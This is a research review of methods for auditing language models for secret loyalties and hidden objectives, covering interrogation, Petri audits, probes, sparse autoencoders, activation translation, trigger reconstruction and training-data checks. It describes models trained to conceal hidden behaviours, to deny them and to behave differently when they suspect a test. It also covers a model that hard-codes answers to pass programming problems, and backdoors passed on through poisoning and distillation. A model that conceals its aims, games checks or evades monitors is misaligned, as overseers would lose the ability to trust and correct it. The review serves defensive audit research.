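They first checked that the loyalty worked, using new conversations written by an AI model that had not written any of the training data. The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the 200 conversations meant to activate it. The models behaved normally in at least 97.5% of conversations that lacked the activation condition, and in at least 99% of conversations about another politician. In ordinary chats, their word choices were almost the same as the original models'.

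The AI judge that scored these conversations agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases, and all five errors were false alarms. It also refused to score some turns. Of 34,447 requests to judge a single turn, 271 failed even after several attempts, and 83% of these failures were in conversations meant to activate the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger calculate that the missing scores could have changed the activation rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. Other auditors should still check for such refusals, because they are most likely in the conversations that matter most to an audit.

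The audits themselves covered five affordance levels, which describe how much the auditor knows.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor is looking for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives. | Any hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties. | The principal, the activation condition and the behaviour |
| 3 | The activation condition, in addition to level 2 | The principal and the behaviour |
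| 4 | The principal, in addition to level 2 | The activation condition and the behaviour |
| 5 | Both the principal and the activation condition | Confirmation |

At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried direct interrogation and the four techniques that exploit the chat format. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each three times, which gave 30 samples for every combination of model, level and technique. They detected nothing in the 1,350 samples from the three models at levels 1 to 3, although a true detection rate of several per cent could easily produce no detections in any one group of 30.

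At level 4, where the prompts named the politician, some techniques began to work:

| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct interrogation | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Prefilled answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefilled scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generation without the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model-written user turns | 10% | 0% | 7% |

These percentages are too rough to rank the techniques, since 17% is five samples out of 30. At level 5, the rate across all five techniques was 5% for the smallest model, 13% for the middle one and 17% for the largest. Direct interrogation of the largest model had the highest single rate, 33%.

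A difference in the tests helps explain the gap between 70% and zero. The 70% comes from conversations in which a user with the right views asks for help, while the five techniques mostly ask the model to describe its loyalty. A model can have a habit without being able to describe it, so a secretly loyal model can pass this kind of questioning no matter how many questions it is asked.

Petri is a fairer test of behaviour, because its auditor can play the right sort of user. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times on each model at each level. The loyalty did not appear at levels 1 to 3, even though the level 3 auditor was told what kind of user to play (but not which politician that user should support). At level 4, Petri's scores for the test models were still about the same as for the original Qwen models.

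At level 5, human readers found loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of the Petri audits of the loyal models, from smallest to largest. But they found it in 70% of the audits of the smallest original Qwen model, so by this measure the clean model looked more loyal than its loyal counterpart. Petri's instructions at level 5 were to play angry supporters who wanted to take extreme action. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with such a user whichever politician is involved, and none of the four Petri scores measured favouritism towards a particular person.

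The estimates are also imprecise because each model had only 20 audits. Ten detections in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. Petri can also miss a loyalty that is certainly present. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of the 7-billion model, with a smaller share of loyal examples in the training data. The loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations designed to activate it, but in 300 Petri audits across all five levels, it appeared only three times, all in one model at level 5.

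The study covers small models, one kind of principal and a narrow behaviour, so its detection rates may not apply to a large model with a broad loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data, and they suggest that access to a model's internals might also help.

### Confirming a suspicion with matched principals

An auditor who already suspects a particular principal can do better. When Lamerton and Roger asked the 7-billion-parameter model the level 5 questions, they detected the loyalty in 18% of 50 samples, compared with 4 to 8% for each of four other politicians. An auditor who had asked about only one of those other politicians would have seen a few apparent confessions and had no way to tell that they were false positives.

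The real principal had nine detections, while the alternatives had between two and four each. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least as wide as nine to four would occur nearly one time in four, so no single comparison is strong evidence. The overall evidence is stronger because the real principal had more detections than each of the four alternatives, and because a separate set of Petri audits gave a similar result on three of its four scores. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, the difference disappeared, because without the right activation condition the loyalty appeared too rarely for the choice of name to make a difference.

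Besides swapping the name, an audit should include a control that keeps the name and reverses the user's aim. The version that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples encouraged extreme action for the politician in 77% of conversations and against the politician in 39%. An auditor who only swapped names would have called this loyalty. Reversing the aim would show that the model had partly learned to respond to extreme talk about this person, whichever side the user was on.

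### The cost of searching blind

An auditor with no suspect could in principle try every plausible principal under every plausible activation condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest 20 Petri conversations as a reasonable budget for each combination. With 200 principals and 50 conditions, that comes to

200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 audits.

They call such a search computationally prohibitive. But at an assumed 50 cents per audit, it would cost $100,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford but most outside auditors could not.

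False alarms add to the work. Suppose 5% of conversations look loyal when there is no loyalty, and the auditor flags any combination with at least five such conversations out of 20. The auditor would then flag about 26 of the 10,000 combinations by chance. Retesting each of them with 200 new conversations would add only about 5,200 conversations. Missed loyalties are a bigger problem. The auditor would catch a loyalty that appears in half the conversations 99% of the time, but would miss one that appears in 18% of them about 70% of the time. The auditor would almost certainly miss a loyalty whose activation condition was not among the 50.

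Auditors could reduce the search to 25,000 audits by testing only the high-priority principals, which Banerjee estimates number roughly 25. Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch a loyalty only once per principal. After a confirmed case, auditors would at least know which name to try first in other models.

Grouping similar candidates might save more if the attacker was careless. In 9 of 17 conversations, the model trained without counterexamples acted for one politician who resembled its principal, so an auditor could have found the right political camp before finding the right person. This would not work on Lamerton and Roger's main models, which almost never acted for anyone other than their principal. Auditors may still need a list of candidates even with access to a model's internals, since 2vane found in *LoyalLens* that a detector built for one principal did not work for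 another.

The activation conditions are harder to list, because almost any situation could be one. Questioning the model may give clues. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using ordinary chat alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs.

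Prefilled answers, generation without the chat format and model-written user turns made almost no difference when the investigator had to write the inputs itself, partly because it often didn't use them. When a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, the success rate rose to between 52% and 58%. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat seldom exposed it, but when the audited models wrote the user's turns, the users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

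Most of the improvement came from models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that learned from example conversations and received the more effective training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from conversations, so they may be closer to this harder case.

Giving the investigator summaries of Petri's standard audits lowered its success rate to 30.9%. It asked roughly a third as many questions of its own and often pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour. The standard seeds mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so an auditor looking for a loyalty should write new ones about the interests of particular principals.

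Auditors can also question a student model trained to imitate the suspect model's answers to everyday requests. The hope is that the student learns the hidden behaviour faster than it learns to conceal it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested this on 14 of the AuditBench models in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Under the most direct questioning, about 22% of the original models' replies included an admission of the hidden behaviour, compared with 65% of the students' replies.

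A student trained on a model with no hidden behaviour almost never confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours. For the other two, it appeared to confess in up to 16.5% of replies. When pressed to name a goal, it tended to invent one about keeping users engaged or promoting its maker. Auditors who try this method therefore need a student like this for comparison. The improvement was much smaller when the student came from a different base model, or when the original seemed to have lost awareness of its own behaviour, which a model with a narrow loyalty may never have had.

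### Models that notice the test

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being audited, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a particular problem for Lamerton and Roger's models, because their loyalty activates only when the situation appears real and not like a researcher's probe. Matched controls do not help, since both versions of a scenario look equally artificial. If the model holds back in both, the measured loyalty effect is zero and the model appears clean.

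Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to make audits more realistic. A classifier checks each message from the auditor model before it is sent, and the auditor rewrites any that look implausible. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions, adding concrete names and places and making temptations less obvious. Together, the two changes reduced the rate of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic counted only cases in which the model said it suspected a test, and had no firm evidence about unstated suspicions.

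Realism can also make a model's inaction harder to interpret. In the revised audits, some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, and Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggested that this was probably because the models had overlooked the opportunity among the everyday material. A loyalty audit could fail in the same way, so auditors should check that the model noticed its chance to help the principal before they count its inaction as evidence that it has no secret loyalty.

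Some clues cannot be removed, because the scenario needs them. An auditor testing whether a model would help its principal win a contract has to give the model a chance to influence who wins one. Auditors can still make everything around that choice genuine. An add-on to the third version of Petri runs audits with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. An auditor with access to real requests could go further and replay them with only the names changed.

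### The July 2026 hackathon

Outsiders could try these methods from 24 to 26 July 2026, at a hackathon run by Apart Research and Formation Research, the organisation where Lamerton works. Entrants could build test models, audit them, study attack methods, develop defences or work on governance. On the page for one of the models provided, *sl-organism-a-7b*, Alamerton told entrants that the model was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and might have a secret loyalty that activated under a narrow condition. They had to work out whether it did and, if so, what the loyalty was. This is roughly level 2, except that they could download the model and knew which original to compare it with.

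In *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, one entrant describes a three-stage audit of this model. Under direct questioning, the model denied having any hidden loyalty. In business and policy scenarios, it played down security flaws in fictional software and advised against disclosing them. The entrant then gave it the same cases about two companies, changing only the name. The model recommended strict financial tests and regulatory scrutiny for one company, but excused the other's market dominance and suggested ways to protect its reputation.

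This is weak evidence of a loyalty, because the account omits the number of conversations and any results from the same test on a clean model. A small model might play down security flaws for any company and treat two names differently because of what it learned in pretraining. Running the same pairs of cases on the original Qwen model, which is free to download, would show how much of the double standard was already there.

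## Auditing with access to the model's internals

The hackathon entrants could download their model as well as talk to it, which made a white-box audit possible, where the auditor also examines the model's weights and activations. If a model neither acts on a loyalty nor admits to it, an auditor can't detect the loyalty from its responses, but its activations might still differ from those of a model without the loyalty.

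### Training a probe

At each word or part of a word (a token), every layer of the network produces a vector *h* of up to several thousand numbers. A probe turns this vector into a probability that some property holds:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The auditor finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* as follows:

1. Collect two sets of conversations that differ in the property, such as ones in which a test model acts for its principal and matched ones in which it does not.
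2. Run the model on both sets and record *h* at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit *w* and *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for the first set and close to 0 for the second.
4. Try the probe on new conversations, preferably about other subjects.

The vector *w* is a direction in activation space, and researchers can also push activations along it to change what the model does, which is called steering.

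Papers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when disloyal replies are rare. Suppose a probe flags 99% of disloyal replies and 1% of the others, and one reply in a thousand is disloyal. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 99 disloyal ones and 999 others.

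In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried probes on sleeper agents, test models that behave well until a trigger appears and then turn harmful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even when their training examples were generic and gave no hint of the trigger. This works only when the trigger is present, so such a probe can detect when somebody uses a backdoor, but an auditor who lacks the trigger can't use it to determine whether a model has one.

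Developers have since used probes for other problems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them against dangerous misuse, but *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that neither company's work addresses misalignment, including the risk that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade the probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to earn its reward. Developers can train probes on many examples of misuse and cheating, but an auditor who only suspects a loyalty has no examples of it. Examples from a test model may not help, since 2vane's probe for one principal failed on another.

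### Reading features from a sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the auditor does not have to choose a property in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *c* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *c* is a constant vector. Researchers call each dictionary entry *d* a feature. For any one token, almost all the coefficients *a* are zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is most active. In a loyalty audit, it would be suspicious if a feature for one company kept activating in conversations unrelated to that company.

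The auditor needs an SAE for the right model and layer, and training one takes a great deal of text. If the hidden aim rarely appeared in that text, the SAE may have no feature for it. The feature labels are also interpretations, and one feature may respond to several unrelated things. Both problems appeared in the best-known test of auditing methods.

### The Anthropic auditing game

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and challenged teams of researchers to find it. The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this aim. It first learned from invented documents about a fictitious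 Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The other five were left out of that further training, so if the model exploited them too, it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data all found the objective, using SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective.

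The winners also had the training data, so their success does not show how much access to the internals helped. Bricken and colleagues later set AI agents the same task. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents, which someone who had planted a loyalty would be unlikely to give an auditor.

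Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. In the original game, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's turns, and 11.4% did when it continued a description of "the assistant". In the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero after it was trained not to confess.

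An SAE trained without the invented documents had a feature that was active both when the rebuilt model exploited a bias and when it processed text about the biases. The researchers found this feature by running the SAE on their own training prompts, which an outside auditor would not have. In the original Llama, the feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have ignored it.

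### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the auditing game with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which they built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy takes an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second uses only the description to produce a new activation *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

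‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

so a good description has to contain most of the information in the activation.

AI agents equipped with an NLA trained on generic text could identify the hidden aim without any access to the suspect model's training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. In a typical success, an agent noticed an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found descriptions of the habit as a known bias of reward models. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models, so they left out what connected the biases.

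An NLA may also show that a model suspects it is being tested when the model doesn't say so, which questioning alone can easily miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the NLA's descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced it. These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strong the model's suspicion is.

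The descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes and claims that recur across several tokens more than specific details. This is a problem for a loyalty audit because the principal's name is the kind of detail that an NLA gets wrong.

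A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that the training objective does not penalise a false addition if the reconstruction stays the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify that a monitor can tell true descriptions from false ones. In Denamganaï's experiments, a probe could read from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but monitors who read the descriptions recovered little of this information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended NLAs to use several layers and tokens at once and to produce fewer false statements. They also found that prolonged training could make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks.

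Activation oracles answer an auditor's questions about an activation, such as whether the model has detected that it is being evaluated. An auditor could ask directly about a particular suspect, but this brings back the problem of leading questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles confidently made up answers to fit the question.

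### Comparing a suspect model with its original

If someone installed a loyalty by fine-tuning, it must lie in the difference between the finished model and the one it started from. An auditor with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, which recovers even an adapter that somebody has merged into the model. The result shows where the network changed, but not what the change does. Activations are easier to interpret. For the same input *x* and the same token, the auditor computes

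Δ*h* = *h*(*x*; suspect model) − *h*(*x*; original model)

and looks for a pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used such differences to infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning. It was significantly more accurate than agents that could only prompt the models.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe the differences. Their test models each concealed a secret word, with 20 words for each of four original models, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the difference is the same whatever the user asks. An auditor can therefore examine it without knowing what, if anything, triggers the loyalty.

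This suggests that a hidden behaviour can leave a trace while it is inactive, but the test conditions made the trace easier to find. The models had to keep a word secret in every conversation, whereas a loyalty that depends on what the user reveals may leave a much fainter trace before the user has said anything. These models had also learned little besides their secret, while a commercial model's fine-tuning changes many things at once. On a different task, detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, the NLAs did better than a black-box method but worse than the best existing methods they were compared with.

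The comparison also requires an original model without the loyalty. If the loyalty entered during pretraining, both models have it, and it may not show up in the difference between them. An outside auditor has to trust the developer about which model is the original.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Instead of looking for a hidden aim, an auditor can try to recover the input that activates it. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, exploits the tendency of models to memorise their training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the steps:

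1. Get the model to reproduce poisoned training examples that it has memorised.
2. Look for strings that recur in them.
3. Rank these strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. It was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms, and it found a working trigger in most, but not all, of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

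Results from other methods also depend on the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on models that classify text. Most recovered the single-token trigger "mb" in only some set-ups, and the paper's own method outperformed the others by an especially large margin on the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously".

All these triggers are fixed strings. Lamerton and Roger's models respond to a kind of user, so there is no single string to recover. A method that finds the general area of a trigger may be more useful for loyalties. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports doing so for two backdoored models from other researchers. For the model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", the method's top group of prompts included "you are now deployed". For the model that responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing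 an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoor, so the auditor would still have had to work out what it did. Both triggers also had a meaning that other prompts could share, which a random password would not have.

### AuditBench

A tool can produce good evidence without helping an investigator reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with AuditBench in February 2026, running their AI investigator 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools. Five tools used the model's internals: an SAE, an activation oracle, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer directly into the words they make most likely), and two that steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession.

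The table shows how the investigator's success rate changed, on average, when it had one of these five tools in addition to ordinary chat.

| How the model learned its hidden behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From documents describing it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Little change | −3.8 points |

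The activation oracle and steering towards confession helped most, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens added little overall. Steering towards honesty cut the success rate across all models from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the investigator then pursued.

One model was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. The SAE surfaced features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask better questions. But the investigator succeeded in 15 runs with prefilled answers written by a helper model, which need no access to the internals. No white-box tool helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

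The investigator also failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

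AuditBench is less informative about loyalties in particular. Its one geopolitical loyalty, a preference for Russia's interests, was among the six behaviours that the researchers used to develop their tools, so success on it would be weak evidence that the tools can find an unfamiliar loyalty. The researchers also warn that models with a narrowly trained behaviour may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely.

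### Knowing about an entity and acting for it

Any capable model has learned about Russia, large companies and well-known politicians, and its activations will reflect this whenever one of them comes up. A probe or an SAE feature that responds to a suspected principal may indicate only this knowledge. The auditor needs evidence that the principal's interests guide what the model does.

One test is to change the model's activations and see whether its behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but also showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers incurred a penalty, converted the change back into activations, and added it to the model's own. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that its information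 about the reward had guided its choice. Auditors could replace the principal's name with a rival's in the same way and see whether the model's decision changes.

Another test is to vary the stakes. A model that simply likes company *A* might favour it by the same amount in every decision. If *A*'s interests are a reason for the model to act, it should favour *A* more when *A* has more to gain. LoyalLens, 2vane's small open-source project, builds this idea into a formula:

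*y* = α + β*m* + γ*c*

Here *y* is how strongly the model leans towards the option that favours the principal, *m* is what the principal has at stake, and *c* is another variable in the fit. The constant α measures liking, and β measures how much the stakes affect the decision. 2vane compares α and β with those of a control model.

2vane tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The loyal model and its control were trained on the same data except for about 120 tokens in the answers. A probe distinguished their activations perfectly, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. But the formula indicated liking rather than a reason to act, and the result was the same for a second small model. By LoyalLens's own measure, its test models had only the cruder kind of loyalty, which is hard to distinguish from bias.

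The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe can separate many pairs of fine-tuned models. 2vane replies that the two models' training differed only in the loyal answers, so nothing else can explain the separation. This shows that the loyal answers caused the difference, but the probe may still be responding to a side effect of training on them rather than to the loyalty itself. An auditor who receives an unknown model will also lack a matched control to compare it with.

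Another hackathon project, xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, released ten small models that can be used in such tests. They are loyal to undisclosed states, companies, leaders and movements, and each has a matched control. Because some categories contain more than one principal, researchers can check, for example, whether a probe for loyalty to one state also works for another. The loyalties are easier to detect than those in Lamerton and Roger's models. Depending on the model, the best black-box test detected the loyalty in 20% to 80% of attempts. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, so there may have been only five attempts per test.

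### What Anthropic relies on interpretability for

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

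One of Lindsey's reasons is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators also increasingly need to work out why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was "thinking" at the time.

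Lindsey thinks that as written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic had already used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, which researchers then checked by other methods. Hypotheses aren't enough to certify that a loyalty is gone. If a monitor finds nothing, that is good evidence only if someone has measured how often it misses loyalties that are present.

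## Checking the training data and rebuilding the model

An investigator who finds nothing conclusive inside a model can look at how its developer made it. Training records may point to a loyalty that tests miss. The developer also needs these records to rebuild the model without the loyalty.

### Working back from the model

Installing a secret loyalty requires interfering with training, which can leave traces such as an unexplained upload, a code change or a training job that nobody ordered. Accidental misalignment can come from data and rewards the developer chose in good faith, so the training records may look normal.

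An investigator can work backwards from the suspect model:

1. Compute the model's cryptographic hash and compare it with the one the developer recorded when training ended. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. A mismatch means that somebody altered or replaced the weights.
2. Run the same matched test on each saved checkpoint (a copy of the weights from partway through training) to find out when the loyalty effect appears.
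3. List everything that shaped the model up to that point, including other models that wrote or scored its training examples.
4. Find out who added each item, who approved it and who could have changed the record.
5. Train small models with and without a suspect item and compare their loyalty effects.

The last step is necessary because suspicious data may have an innocent explanation. A researcher who builds test models might accidentally let the models' transcripts leak into an ordinary training set. The experiment can show that the data produces a loyalty, but not whether anyone intended it to.

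The records are of little use if a suspect can rewrite them, so the company should deposit hashes and lists of training data with an outside body during training.

### Having a model read the training data

A training set may contain far too many conversations for people to read, but an AI model can rate them. Lamerton and Roger tried this on 100 random conversations from each data mix for their test models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each conversation was as training data. They did not mention loyalties or the politician in the prompt. They then counted how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

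| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among these | 95% interval for the true proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 36% to 92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 6% to 79% |

The intervals overlap too much for these counts to show whether the monitor's precision falls as the poison becomes rarer. In the first mix, the monitor clearly did better than chance, since seven conversations picked at random would include five or more poisoned ones only about once in 2,000 attempts. In the last mix, three random picks would include at least one poisoned conversation about once in 11 attempts, so the result could easily be luck.

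Lamerton and Roger do not report how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed, but we can estimate it roughly. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, and the monitor gave nine of them (about 40%) the top rating. Some of the others may have been counterexamples, in which the model refuses to help and nothing looks wrong. The monitor also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, about 2% of the harmless ones.

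If these rates held for a million conversations, 1,000 of them poisoned, the monitor would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and more than 20,000 harmless ones. Investigators would have to read more than fifty flagged conversations to find each poisoned one. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to trigger an investigation, which is reasonable when three samples are flagged but much harder to act on when 20,000 are.

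The poisoned conversations were also unusually easy to spot, because the model in them encouraged extreme action. Examples that taught a model to review one supplier's software too leniently would look like ordinary code reviews. An auditor who suspected loyalty to a particular supplier could have the monitor compare how the whole dataset treats that supplier and its rivals, instead of rating one conversation at a time.

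### Auditing a fine-tuning job

Training data is more useful when the auditor can also question the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent can read the customer's dataset, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a safety benchmark and write code. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested the agent on eight known attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times.

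With all its tools, the agent detected the attacks in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected them in 23.1% when it could only look at individual training examples, and in 1.4% when it could only question the models. The data helped because the agent could use it to decide what to ask. For example, it could spot a trigger in the data and then try it on the model. A tool that summarised the whole dataset helped the agent find an attack whose examples made up only 1% of the data.

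The false-alarm rate is uncertain because 1% of 100 audits is a single false alarm, and those audits covered only five harmless jobs. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some of the alarms had a basis. For instance, fine-tuning a model on Kashmiri unintentionally made it sometimes answer harmful requests.

Running the audit ten separate times and having another agent review the results before giving its own score raised the detection rate without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. The agents used only the data and questions to the models. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and current models would probably do better.

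All eight attacks made a model answer harmful requests, which is what the benchmark measured. A model that follows every safety rule but favours one company might receive a low risk score. To catch such a model, the agent would also have to compare how it treats different principals.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

The attack that the agent detected least often relied on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of random numbers. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers, without the prompt. When asked for its favourite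 animal, the student names cats more often than before. The teacher's preference seems to slightly change which numbers it chooses, and the student can acquire the preference by learning to choose numbers the same way. Filtering training data by its content can therefore miss harmful data.

It is unclear how much this matters for loyalties, because the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the system prompt and the rank of the student's adapter, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 19.9% under a different one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), where the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, only two of five traits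 passed strongly to the student.

More complex behaviours can also pass from teacher to student. One AuditBench model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on this model's replies to single messages, which cannot show this escalation. Under the most direct questioning, the student still described the behaviour in over 80% of its replies. This is consistent with Nief and colleagues' findings, because the student also used an adapter and began with nearly the same weights as its teacher. But Prasanna and colleagues measured whether students admitted to the behaviour, and a student might describe a behaviour without adopting it.

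A model can also pick up a trait from the scores used to train it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, but a judge model with a hidden preference scored them, and the student acquired that preference. The experiments detected no transfer when the judge was built on another model or had acquired the same preference from different data. An investigator therefore needs to know which models wrote and scored the training examples, and what those models were built from. Tests of the finished model should include the system prompt that the developer used in training.

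### What a successor inherits

Developers often train a new model (the student) to imitate an existing one (the teacher), which is called distillation. The student can learn from text that the teacher writes or, in logit distillation, from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse almost every request containing a trigger. The students learned from the teachers' answers to ordinary requests, which included no examples of the backdoor.

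With the trigger that transferred best, students that learned from text refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, hardly more than before. Students that learned from probabilities refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%. A clean set of prompts therefore doesn't protect a student that copies the probabilities of a teacher with a backdoor.

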